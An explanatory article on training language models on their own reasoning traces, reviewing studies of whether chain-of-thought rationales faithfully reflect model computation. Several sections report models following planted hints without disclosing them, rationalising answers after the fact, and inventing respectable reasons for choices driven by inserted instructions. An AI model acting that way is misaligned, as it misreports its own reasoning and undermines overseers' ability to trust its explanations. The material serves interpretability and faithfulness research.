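# Training small models on their own reasoning, and whether the distilled rationales reflect what the models compute

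## What is self-distillation of reasoning, and what would make a rationale faithful?

Self-distillation of reasoning means training a language model on reasoning that the model or a copy of it has written. Developers use it to make the model write better reasoning or to let it reach an answer without writing any. It raises the question of whether the reasons a trained model writes still reflect how it reaches its answers.

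A language model takes in a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every token that could come next. It writes by choosing one token, adding it to the sequence and starting again. In the first stage of training, developers adjust the model's parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) so that it gives higher probability to the tokens that actually came next in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues this on a smaller, chosen set of texts. For a question *x* and a target text with tokens *y₁* to *yₙ*, the developers minimise

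−[log p(*y₁* | *x*) + log p(*y₂* | *x*, *y₁*) + … + log p(*yₙ* | *x*, *y₁*, …, *yₙ₋₁*)]

which makes the model more likely to write the target text when it meets the question.

Many models write out steps before they answer. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, or trace. For example, if asked how many pens are left after someone takes 5 from 3 boxes of 12, a model might write "36, then 31" and answer 31. The trace is "36, then 31", and it becomes a rationale when a reader takes it as the explanation of the answer. Writing a trace often improves accuracy, but by very different amounts. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that it raised one assistant model's accuracy on algebra problems from 28% to 43%, while on easy school science questions the model scored 96% with or without it.

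### Where the training signal comes from

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's output, which may be text the teacher wrote or its probabilities for each next token. In self-distillation, the teacher and student start as the same model and differ at most in the information or instructions developers give them. Research on distilled reasoning uses three arrangements, two of which are self-distillation.

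A model can learn from its own earlier outputs. It writes traces and answers for many questions, the developers discard the attempts with wrong answers, and they fine-tune the model on the rest. STaR (Zelikman et al., 2022) works roughly this way, according to the summary in *Thinking LLMs* (2024). This filter depends only on the final answer, so a trace that ran "38, then 31" would pass because 31 is correct.

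A model (the student) can also learn from a copy of itself (the teacher) that has privileged information, meaning material the student does not see. For example, the teacher might get the pens question with a worked solution, while the student gets only the question. Training then moves the student's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's. Both copies start with the same abilities, so any advantage the teacher has comes from the solution.

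Finally, the teacher can be a larger model, which is distillation in the ordinary sense. In *Making Reasoning Matter*, Paul, West and colleagues (2024) trained models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on rationales from the much larger GPT-3. Much of the evidence about the faithfulness of distilled rationales comes from students of larger models. It may not carry over to self-distillation, because these students learn to imitate steps that suited a different network, and those steps may fit their own computation less well than steps they wrote themselves.

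In any of these arrangements, the student can train off-policy, on a fixed set of texts written beforehand, or on-policy, on texts it writes as it learns.

Developers also have different aims. Some want better traces, while others want internalisation, where the model learns to give the answer without some or all of the steps it used to write, so that "36, then 31" becomes "31". Some methods replace the missing words with latent thoughts, which are internal vectors that the model feeds back to itself. If a model has internalised every step, there is no rationale to judge, but we can still ask whether it works out 36 on the way to 31.

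### What "faithful" means

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) give the usual definition of a faithful explanation as one that "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They worry about cases like a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached it. They argue that human ratings can't settle whether an explanation is faithful, because people who already knew how the model worked wouldn't need the explanation.

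Jacovi and Goldberg also advise against judging faithfulness against correct answers, because an explanation should account for a model's mistakes too. If a model wrongly computes 38, subtracts 5 and answers 33, the rationale "38, then 33" is faithful even though 38 is wrong.

A rationale can also describe a correct method that the model didn't use. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, adds 36 and 59. One pathway inside the model estimated the rough size of the sum while another determined that it ended in 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Most people would accept that explanation, but the researchers found no sign that the model had used this method. According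 to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), this is probably because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but learned to calculate them without any such guide.

Claude gave that explanation after its answer. A trace comes before the answer and can influence it, but the trace can also misdescribe how the model reached the answer. A model could write "36, then 31" while getting 31 by adding two full boxes and a box of seven (12 + 12 + 7). The rationale would correctly solve the problem about the pens without describing the model's computation.

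Readers are also poor at telling from the text which steps affected the answer. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had models continue their reasoning 50 times from each point in a trace and counted how often they reached the original answer. The change in that rate from one point to the next measures how much the step between them mattered. In one geometry solution, two steps began with a suspicion that there was an error. One had no effect, while the other raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to about 94%. Language models that judged steps from the text alone were much less accurate than the measurements would have allowed.

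A persuasive reasoning trace sometimes looks suspicious only when compared with another. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models pairs of opposite questions. When asked whether a river in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared hemispheres and answered no. When asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrote that such a comparison means little across continents, and usually answered no again. Across 4,834 pairs, the rate of systematic contradictions ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to about 13% for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers interpret this as post-hoc rationalisation, or reasoning written to support an answer already fixed. They concede that a reworded question might lead a model to recall different facts, but their probing experiments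 found part of the bias inside the model before the reasoning began, which favours their interpretation.

Nobody has a full record of a model's actual reasoning to compare with its rationale, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly. Jacovi and Goldberg expected any explanation to be unfaithful in some cases, because it simplifies what it explains, so they argued for measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of classifying explanations as faithful or not. Current tests fall into three families.

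### Causal dependence: edit the trace

A rationale shows causal dependence if the answer changes when the content of the trace changes. In the pens example, a researcher replaces 36 with 38 and lets the model continue. If it now answers 33, the answer depended on the written number in the way the arithmetic implies. If it answers 29, the trace had an effect, but not the one a reader would expect. An answer of 31 is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the trace or may have noticed the error and corrected it without saying so.

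Lanham and colleagues ran the early experiments of this type on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model that was not a product of self-distillation. They cut traces short, inserted mistakes, and replaced whole traces with rows of dots. On algebra problems, the model's answer with the full trace differed from its answer without one more than 60% of the time. On three sets of science questions, the two answers differed less than 10% of the time. The dots did not improve accuracy, so the benefit of a trace did not come merely from having more tokens to compute over. How often a trace changed the answer also had little to do with how much it improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, the traces influenced many answers but raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

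Paul and colleagues describe the same idea as mediation, where the question affects the answer partly through the trace. They altered a question, obtained a trace for the altered version, and placed it under the original question. In the pens example, this would mean pasting "48, then 43" from a version with 4 boxes under the version with 3. The resulting fall in accuracy is the indirect effect, the part of the question's influence that passes through the trace. GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when given altered reasoning. A strong model may be right to ignore the pasted trace on an easy question, since the trace is wrong, so a low score is limited evidence about faithfulness.

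### Disclosure: plant a hint

In the disclosure test, a researcher adds a line to the pens question saying that a professor thinks the answer is 30. If the model's answer changes from 31 to 30, the hint evidently influenced it, and the researcher checks whether the trace mentions the hint. A trace that reads "36, minus 5, is 30" would fail because it leaves the hint out. If the answer stays at 31, the test gives no result, so it works best on questions where a hint can change the model's answer.

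Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) recount in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* that Turpin and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 and Chen and colleagues adapted it in 2025. Turpin's and Chen's groups both found that models often followed a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) repeated the test on three small instruction-tuned models in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. In every setting, at least 80% of the traces where the model switched its answer did not mention the hint.

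Rates like this depend heavily on where researchers look and what they count. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open-weight reasoning models followed a misleading hint. Words related to the hint appeared in the trace but not in the visible answer in 55.4% of cases, and were absent from both in only 11.8%. Young counted keywords, while Lewis-Lim and colleagues applied the stricter standard that the trace must acknowledge the hint as the reason for the answer, so the two studies' figures are not comparable.

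Zaman and Srivastava argue that an omission may show only that a trace is incomplete, since a short text can't list everything that affected an answer. To support this, they sampled many traces per question. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 traces from Gemma 3 4B would mention it approached 90%. Extra samples made little difference when hints were hidden in formatting or metadata. These results suggest that some omissions are a matter of chance and selection. They are less helpful to someone who has only one trace, because a mention in another sample doesn't make that trace complete.

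### Internal correspondence: look for the 36

The third group of tests compares the rationale with the model's internal states. A model passes each token through a stack of layers, and its state at that token after each layer is a long list of numbers. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a value, such as 36, from that list. The logit lens applies the model's own output step to an earlier layer's state, which shows which tokens the model would rank highest from that state. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a state as a few active features from a very large set. Each feature is a direction in the model's activity that represents a recognisable concept.

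These tools show what a model's internal state contains. To learn whether the model uses that information, researchers change the model's activity and watch the output. Ablation removes part of the activity, and patching replaces part of it with activity from another run. When Anthropic replaced the concept of Texas with that of California while Claude was naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

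In the pens example, a researcher might train a probe to find 36 in the model's internal states just before the model writes it, then replace those states with the matching ones from a run with 4 boxes. If the model subtracts 5 from an internal 36, the patched run should give the answer 43.

In the closest real study to this, *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". In Qwen2.5-7B, probes recovered the value of B at most 50.5% of the time before the trace began and every time once it was under way. Patching the states of the trace could change the final answer, but patching those of the question could not. They concluded that the model works out each step as it writes it, and that its traces are faithful in this respect.

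Probes alone would not have supported that conclusion. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) showed that a digit copied from the question can be present in the last state before the answer even when an ordinary probe recovers it at most 52% of the time, so a failed probe is weak evidence that a value is absent. A successful probe is also ambiguous, because everything Merin varied in a question, even an irrelevant colour word, left some mark on that state. A probe that seems to find 36 could be responding to the 3 and the 12. In a version of the Kudo task without a trace, a probe recovered the intermediate value up to 58% of the time just before the answer. But replacing the entire state at each position between the equation and that point almost never (0.2–0.3% of pairs) produced the answer that a stored intermediate value would predict, so the value was partly readable there but not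 used on its own. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that features active both with and without a trace need not be the ones that drive the answer.

### Why one test does not stand in for another

A model's answer can depend on reasoning that the model doesn't report when asked to explain the answer. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences into the traces of three open models, such as an instruction to leave Einstein off a list of great scientists out of hatred for humans. The expected names appeared in over 99% of lists before the insertion and in 8% to 26% after it, depending on the model. When the researchers asked why a name was missing, the models cited the inserted reason in 1% to 18% of cases and usually made up a more respectable one. The trace itself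 contained the reason in plain words, so this result concerns whether a model discloses its reasoning in a later explanation.

A model can also disclose a hint in its trace without relying on the trace to reach its answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tracked a model's confidence in its final answer after each step of its trace. On hard science questions, the reasoning model QwQ-32B sometimes acknowledged that it was following a hint, but its confidence in the hinted answer was already high before the first step and barely changed afterwards, so the trace had little influence on the answer. They saw the opposite in some students of larger teachers, which never acknowledged the hint in their traces but were steered towards the hinted answer by those traces.

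Internal correspondence and dependence can also occur separately. Suppose a model works out 36 and then 31 while it reads the pens question, and afterwards writes down those steps. Changing 36 to 38 in the written steps would leave its answer at 31, so it would fail the editing test even though its rationale is accurate. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning written after the answer is settled may still describe how the model settled it. They also considered an answer that depends on the trace through something readers can't see, such as a code in the punctuation or choice of words. Such a model would respond to edits even though the stated steps explained nothing. When they had a language model reword the traces, accuracy stayed about the same, so they found no sign of such a code in the model they tested.

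## How does a model learn from reasoning it wrote earlier?

A model that can already solve some problems can write its own training examples. Developers need questions with known answers, but no worked solutions. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, gave the method its standard form:

1. The model writes a trace and an answer for every question, with a few worked examples in the prompt to show the format.
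2. The developers keep the attempts that reach the known answer and discard the rest.
3. They fine-tune the model on the attempts they kept.
4. The fine-tuned model writes a new set of attempts, and the cycle repeats until accuracy stops rising.

In STaR, step 3 always starts again from the original model, to avoid overfitting. Each round of training is off-policy.

The fine-tuning loss is the usual one. The target text is a trace *r* followed by an answer *y*, so the loss for a question *x* splits into two terms:

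−log p(*r* | *x*) − log p(*y* | *x*, *r*)

The first term covers the trace tokens and the second covers the answer tokens. *Beyond the Answer* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested what each term contributes by training Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on questions that require combining facts from several supplied passages. The traces were originally the model's own, but a separate model had rewritten many of them. With both terms in the loss, the student answered 59.2% of new questions correctly, compared with 40.4% without the answer tokens and 57.3% without the trace tokens. On a second test of the same kind, removing the trace tokens lowered its accuracy from 65.2% to 41.7%. The model had scored 51.6% on that test before any training, so the training helped beyond its source only when the student learned to predict the trace.

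The recipe also approximates reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training raises the probability of those that earn a reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the expected total reward *J* rises fastest in the direction

∇*J* = Σ E[ 1(*ŷ* = *y*) · ∇ log p(*r̂*, *ŷ* | *x*) ]

where *r̂* and *ŷ* are the trace and answer the model wrote, the sum runs over the questions, and 1(*ŷ* = *y*) is the reward. Wrong attempts contribute zero, which is the filter in step 2. In a correct attempt, the reward is the same for every token, whether or not that token helped. If the model writes "38, then 31" for the pens question, training makes the 38 more likely along with the 31.

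### STaR and the hint

Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, it scored 36.6% when prompted to reason, 60.0% after fine-tuning on the answers alone, and 68.8% after training on its own filtered traces. On grade-school maths problems, it scored 5.8% after training on answers and 10.1% after training on traces, so the method helped, but accuracy remained low.

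In the basic cycle, a model gets no training signal from problems it fails, so it stops improving once it stops solving new ones. To address this, the researchers added a step they called rationalisation. When the model got a question wrong, they marked the correct option in the prompt and asked for reasoning again. If the new trace ended in the correct answer, they removed the hint and added the trace to the training set, as if the model had found it unaided. In the pens example, a model that first answered 33 would see that the answer is 31, write a trace that ends in 31, and then train on that trace under the original question.

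Rationalisation raised the common-sense score from 68.8% to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% scored by a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times larger. It made little difference on the maths problems (10.7% against 10.1% without it), where it supplied only about 0.5% of the training set. It also sped up learning on a third task, adding long numbers, where accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round.

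The filter works best when a wrong trace rarely leads to a right answer. In long addition a slip usually spoils the sum. In a question with five options, a guess is right 20% of the time, and the filter will pass whatever reasoning came with it. One trace that survived concerned where a small dog is likely to bark after a squirrel runs home. It stated that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded that the answer was "tree". When the researchers sampled more varied attempts to get more training data, they got more correct answers with bad reasoning, and on addition the written steps drifted into nonsense. (Whether training traces need sound steps at all is a separate question, and the answer is less obvious than this suggests.)

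For questions the model got right both before and after training, crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank its later rationales above its earlier ones. This is evidence that the rationales are plausible in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, but not direct evidence that they are faithful. A side experiment is more informative about faithfulness. In some runs, the researchers left hints in part of the training data so that the model would not lose the ability to use them, and the model learned that the hinted option was always correct. Asked where Billy might have waited for his wife to arrive from France, it wrote that people can wait for flights at an airport, but then chose the hinted option, "train station", which nothing in its reasoning supported.

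### Why small models often get a larger teacher

A model must solve some problems before it can learn from its solutions. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not begin learning this way even on arithmetic. Developers therefore often train small models on traces from a larger one. This is ordinary distillation rather than self-distillation, but the rest of the method is the same.

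The best-known example comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, mainly by reinforcement learning. The company then fine-tuned open models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, the students, on 800,000 samples generated with R1, without giving them any reinforcement learning. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarises the recipe as generating long solutions, keeping the correct ones and fine-tuning on them. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for school students, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 28.9% of the problems and the 32-billion-parameter model solved 72.6%. GPT-4o, a much larger model that did not write long reasoning traces, solved 9.3%.

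DeepSeek also trained a 32-billion-parameter model without a teacher, and after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning the model reached only 47.0%. But the advantage of a teacher varies. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites a similar comparison by the French company Mistral, in which a distilled 24-billion-parameter model averaged 60.7% and its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning alone averaged 58.9%.

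One explanation is that a teacher supplies solutions the student would almost never write. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) measured how often models solved a problem at least once in a given number of attempts. It found that a 7-billion-parameter student of R1 stayed well above its starting model however many attempts both had, whereas reinforcement learning was limited to what the starting model could already reach. Answer-filtered self-training should face the same limit, since the filter can only select from what the model writes. The limit isn't absolute for small models, though. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter model failed, but a later attempt started from a model already specialised in mathematics and reached 22.3% on the AIME. The ordinary instruction-tuned version of that model scored 7.9%.

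### When the teacher's traces are too far from the student's

Training on a stronger model's reasoning does not always produce a better student. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned ten students on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. Two teachers of equal size wrote the solutions, one producing long traces with the checking and backtracking typical of reasoning models, and the other producing short traces. Averaged over five tests, a student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 34.2% after training on the short traces and 27.0% after training on the long ones. A 3-billion-parameter student also did better with the short traces (43.4% against 40.3%). At 7 billion parameters the long traces gave better results, and a 32-billion-parameter student did far better with them (73.0% against 59.3%).

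The size of the teacher mattered less than the length of the traces. A 3-billion-parameter student averaged 39.4% when its teacher was the same model, which is in effect self-distillation, and barely more, 39.7%, when its teacher had 72 billion parameters.

In *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation*, Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2025) controlled the comparison more tightly. Their two 32-billion-parameter teachers were derived from the same model, and the researchers used only the 6,445 problems that both teachers had solved in every mode of answering. A 3-billion-parameter student averaged 26.7% after training on the ordinary teacher's solutions and 20.1% after training on the reasoning model's full traces. Since the problems were the same and every solution was correct, the difference came from how the teachers wrote.

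These results seem to conflict with DeepSeek's success with a student of 1.5 billion parameters. Data probably explains part of the difference, because DeepSeek used over a hundred times as many samples. The starting model may explain some of the rest. Li, Yue and colleagues found that long traces harmed small models specialised in mathematics much less than general models of the same size, and at least one of DeepSeek's small students, the 7-billion-parameter one, began as such a specialist. They also found that their 3-billion-parameter student reached 45.9% when trained on one long trace for every four short ones, better than with either kind alone.

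A correct trace can be hard to learn from because the loss is large wherever the student gives a low probability to the teacher's next token, and many of those tokens may reflect style more than mathematics. In the same study, the rankings of words like "wait", "But" and "Let" changed most during training. *Hint Tuning* (2026) found that a model learned better from its own traces than from those of the stronger R1. It gives a similar explanation, that a student trained on another model's traces has to learn a new notation and level of detail as well as improve.

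In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested the mismatch on individual traces by giving a student model the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution and letting it continue. A model with 0.6 billion parameters reached the right answer 71.0% of the time, and one with 4 billion did so 91.9% of the time. On the half of the traces that were hardest for the smallest model to continue, its rate was only 48.0%. These results show that a correct solution can be of little use to a particular student, although they reflect general ability as well as fit, because a larger model would also solve more of these problems without help.

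Rewriting the student's own attempts is one way to keep the style familiar. Li, Shi and colleagues had a second model either revise the student's draft or write a fresh solution from the same evidence. On the test that was not the source of the training questions, students trained on the revised drafts scored 68.6%, while those trained on the fresh solutions scored 48.3%.

Another option is to give the student the conclusion and have it write the whole trace. *Weasel* (2026), a study of models that operate websites, reports that fine-tuning a reasoning model on another model's traces could make it worse. It therefore showed the model the expert's next action and asked it to write reasoning that led there. This is STaR's rationalisation step, applied to every example. It seems to combine two advantages, since the style is the student's own and the conclusion is always right.

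### What happens when the model sees the answer first

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, found that this step can do serious damage. They asked Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems under two conditions. In one it saw only the problem. In the other it also saw the correct answer and an instruction to write reasoning that arrives at it. They kept only traces with correct final answers, and only the 935 problems that had one under both conditions. They then fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-8B on each set in the same way. Both are cases of self-distillation, but in the second the model acts as a teacher with privileged information. (On-policy methods also use a teacher that sees the solution, but there the student trains on text it wrote without it, so the result need not carry over.)

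On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, the model scored 95.2% before training. The copy trained on blind traces, written without the answer in view, scored 95.1%, while the copy trained on answer-shown traces scored 78.9%. On 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the blind-trace copy scored 71.7% and the answer-shown copy scored 44.4%. The copies' scores are averages over three training runs, and the gap appeared in every run. Both copies scored 95.3% on the easiest level of MATH-500, but they were about 20 points apart on the two hardest levels.

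The answer-shown traces were usually shorter, which might have explained the damage. To check, the researchers cut each blind trace to the length of its counterpart, kept the correct answer at the end, and trained another copy. That copy scored 95.0%, so the damage came from the content of the answer-shown traces, not their length.

Most of the harm came from asking the model to justify a known result, rather than from showing it the answer. The researchers kept the answer in the prompt and changed only the instruction. When they told the model to derive the result first and state the answer only at the end, the student trained on the traces scored 90.7%. With two instructions that did not ask for reasoning towards the answer, students scored 93.7% and 94.3%.

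#### Early answers

The correct answer appeared within the first fifth of the reasoning in 47.4% of answer-shown traces and 26.6% of blind ones. A blind trace can also contain the answer early, for instance if the model solves the problem quickly or the number occurs in an intermediate step. The researchers split the answer-shown traces into early-answer and late-answer groups and trained on each separately. In the first run, the student trained on the 438 early-answer traces scored 64.2%, and the student trained on the 497 late-answer traces scored 86.2%.

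Because early answers might be more common on certain problems, the researchers also trained students on the blind traces for the same two groups of problems. These students scored 94.0% and 94.8%, which rules out the choice of problems as the cause. With that small difference subtracted, students trained on early-answer traces scored an average of 16.9 points lower over three runs than those trained on late-answer traces. The researchers then deleted only the line where the result first appeared in each early-answer trace, typically about 1.4% of the text, and the student's score rose from 64.2% to 88.8%.

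The student trained on traces written with the answer shown also learned to state its answer early. On MATH-500, where it saw no answers, it stated its final answer in the first fifth of its reasoning 48.7% of the time, compared with 36.5% for the student trained on traces written without the answer and 38.7% for the original model. On problems that all three models solved, the gap was 9.4 points. Part of the gap reflects length, because this student wrote longer traces at test time, despite training on shorter ones, and a fifth of a longer trace covers more text. Counting only answers stated within a fixed number of characters reduced the gap to between 2.3 and 4.4 points.

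It also failed to reach any answer within the allowed length on 7.4% of problems, against 0.4% for the other student. Lee and colleagues suggest that it had learned to write towards a conclusion it no longer had. An early answer is a warning sign of post-hoc rationalisation but not proof of it, because the later steps may still be able to change the answer. Checking this would require editing those steps and seeing whether the answer changes.

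#### Which models and tasks suffer

Training on its own blind traces preserved Qwen3-8B's accuracy but did not raise it. That is what one would expect of a model that already solves 95% of such problems, since the training set contains only solutions it could already write. The researchers repeated the comparison on seven other models, with the following accuracy on MATH-500:

| Model | Before training | After its own blind traces | After its own answer-shown traces |
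|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 95.2 | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.0 | 94.0 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 92.6 | 89.6 | 59.8 |
| Llama-Nemotron-8B | 95.4 | 92.2 | 74.6 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 94.4 | 94.8 | 82.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 88.2 | 92.2 | 83.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 79.6 | 89.7 | 82.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 77.8 | 65.8 | 64.6 |

Six of the rows come from single training runs, so small differences mean little. Blind self-training helped two models with room to improve, but it lowered the weakest model's score by 12 points, so it isn't safe for every model. Answer-shown traces did worse than blind traces in every row. They still raised the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek student's score from 79.6% to 82.4%, and a developer who saw only that improvement would not know that blind traces would have raised it to 89.7%.

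The loss was largest for models whose traces stated the answer early much more often when the answer was shown, with a correlation of 0.96 across the eight models. Answer-shown traces also harmed students that had not written them. Qwen3-8B scored 93.0% when trained on blind traces from GLM-Z1-9B and 82.8% when trained on answer-shown ones. In programming, where the "answer" was a reference solution and the filter required code to pass its tests, the loss was 9 to 10 points.

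There was no detectable loss on two multiple-choice tests of knowledge and science. On the harder one, GPQA-Diamond, the blind student scored 37.6% and the answer-shown student 40.2%, a difference within the noise. Lee and colleagues attribute the lack of loss to the format, because choosing an option requires less derivation. The damage may also have stayed closer to mathematics, the only subject these students had trained on.

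The null result may also explain why rationalisation helped in the original STaR experiments. Final accuracy improved most clearly on multiple-choice questions with rationales a sentence or two long. GPT-J had failed many of those questions, so the hint gave it training material it would otherwise have lacked. Lee and colleagues tried STaR's version on Qwen3-8B, showing the answer only for problems the model had failed. The student scored 91.2%, against 95.2% with the blind traces alone, so the extra problems did not make up for the model having written their solutions with the answer in view.

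A correctness filter cannot catch any of this, because every trace in both of the main training sets ended in the right answer. Checking where the answer first appears works better, but models trained on traces where it appeared late still did much worse than models trained on traces written without seeing the answer. It is more reliable to know whether the model could see the answer when it wrote the trace, and what the prompt asked it to do.

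Results from reading comprehension complicate that advice. Li, Shi and colleagues tested a STaR-style method on questions about supplied passages. Training on the student's own correct traces, unmodified, raised its accuracy from 34.2% to 42.6%, while training on the STaR-style set, which included rationalised traces, raised it to 51.0%. In these tasks the prompt already contains the evidence, so a model given the answer can point to the passages that support it, whereas in a hard mathematics problem it has to find the steps itself. That could explain why the two studies' results differ, but neither study directly varied whether the evidence was in the prompt.

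## What happens when a model is taught by a copy of itself that sees the solution?

In on-policy self-distillation, the student writes each trace from the question alone, and the copy that sees the solution only scores the tokens. In some settings the student avoids the damage Lee and colleagues found, as this setup gave reason to hope, but in others it loses a comparable amount of accuracy.

Zhao, Xie and colleagues introduced the method for mathematical reasoning in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (January 2026). They describe it as close in spirit to the context distillation of Snell and colleagues (2022), in which a model answers with extra text in its prompt and then trains on those answers without the text. Context distillation is off-policy because the teacher writes the training text. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) traces the idea of training with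 information that will be missing later to work by Vapnik and Vashist in 2009.

### How the training works

1. The student writes a trace for a question.
2. The teacher reads the question, a reference solution, an instruction to solve the problem in its own way, and then the student's trace. It writes nothing, but at each position in the trace it gives a probability to every possible next token.
3. Training changes the student's parameters so that its probabilities at those positions move towards the teacher's.

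Zhao and colleagues keep the teacher fixed at the model's original parameters because they found this more stable than updating it along with the student.

For a question *x* with solution *s*, let the student's trace be *ŷ₁* to *ŷ_N*. At position *n*, the student's and teacher's distributions over the next token are

*Sₙ* = p(· | *x*, *ŷ₁*, …, *ŷₙ₋₁*)

*Tₙ* = p(· | *x*, *s*, *ŷ₁*, …, *ŷₙ₋₁*)

and the objective to minimise is

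*L* = E[ (1/*N*) Σ *D*(*Tₙ*, *Sₙ*) ]

where E averages over questions and the traces the student writes for them. *D* is a divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. Nothing in the objective checks whether the student's answer is right. Unlike STaR, this method gets a signal from every token of every attempt, right or wrong.

Researchers use three divergences. Two are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences KL(*T*‖*S*) and KL(*S*‖*T*), where KL(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*v*) ln[*P*(*v*)/*Q*(*v*)], summed over all tokens *v*. They are different choices because KL divergence depends on direction. The third, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, mixes the two distributions and averages the KL divergences from each distribution to the mixture.

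Suppose the student has written "36, then 31" for the pens question. It gives a probability of 0.30 to "wait", which would begin a check, and 0.70 to "so", which would lead straight to the answer. The teacher gives them 0.05 and 0.95. The divergence from student to teacher is

KL(*S*‖*T*) = 0.30 ln(0.30/0.05) + 0.70 ln(0.70/0.95) ≈ 0.538 − 0.214 ≈ 0.32 nats

KL(*T*‖*S*), the divergence between the teacher's distribution *T* and the student's distribution *S*, is about 0.20 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.06. Both reach zero only when the student's probability for "wait" has dropped to the teacher's 0.05, so training makes the student less likely to write "wait". The teacher has little reason to check 31, because the solution in its prompt includes that number. The student doesn't see the solution, but it learns to skip the check too.

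### Accuracy and cost

Zhao and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3, which can write a long trace before answering (its thinking mode) or respond without one. They compared their method with fine-tuning on the reference solutions and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of attempts at each question and favours those that score above the group's average. The table gives average accuracy (%) on three sets of competition problems: AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and the 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament (HMMT).

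| Model | Before training | Fine-tuning on solutions | GRPO, best checkpoints | Self-distillation, step 100 | Self-distillation, best checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8 | 59.8 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.2 | 58.6 | 62.7 | 61.4 | 63.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.1 | 35.8 | 37.7 | 42.5 | 43.4 |

Self-distillation's gain over GRPO is clear for the smallest model and small for the others. The "best checkpoints" columns take the highest score on each test separately, which inflates the scores of both methods. At a fixed 100 training steps, self-distillation beat GRPO's best results only at 1.7 billion parameters, and Zhao and colleagues warn that longer training can make performance collapse.

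In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026), self-distillation used much less computation than GRPO when both methods trained on the same problems for 50 steps. Self-distillation generated one trace of at most 1,024 tokens per question, while GRPO generated eight of up to 16,000 tokens each, so GRPO could generate up to 125 times as many tokens. For Qwen3-1.7B, self-distillation took 0.66 GPU-hours and raised accuracy from 34.0% to 38.0%, while GRPO took 114 GPU-hours and raised it to 37.1%. For Qwen3-8B, self-distillation took 2.2 GPU-hours and GRPO took 280, but accuracy fell from 64.1% to 60.8% with self-distillation and to 63.4% with GRPO.

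#### The words that dominate the signal

Zhao and colleagues divided tokens into mathematical terms and style words, such as "maybe" and "because". In the set-up they chose for Qwen3-1.7B, the average divergence between teacher and student was 0.85 on style words and 0.14 on mathematical terms. To stop style words from dominating training, they used KL(*T*‖*S*) and capped how much any one vocabulary token could add to it at each position. The cap prevented a loss of accuracy in the smallest model.

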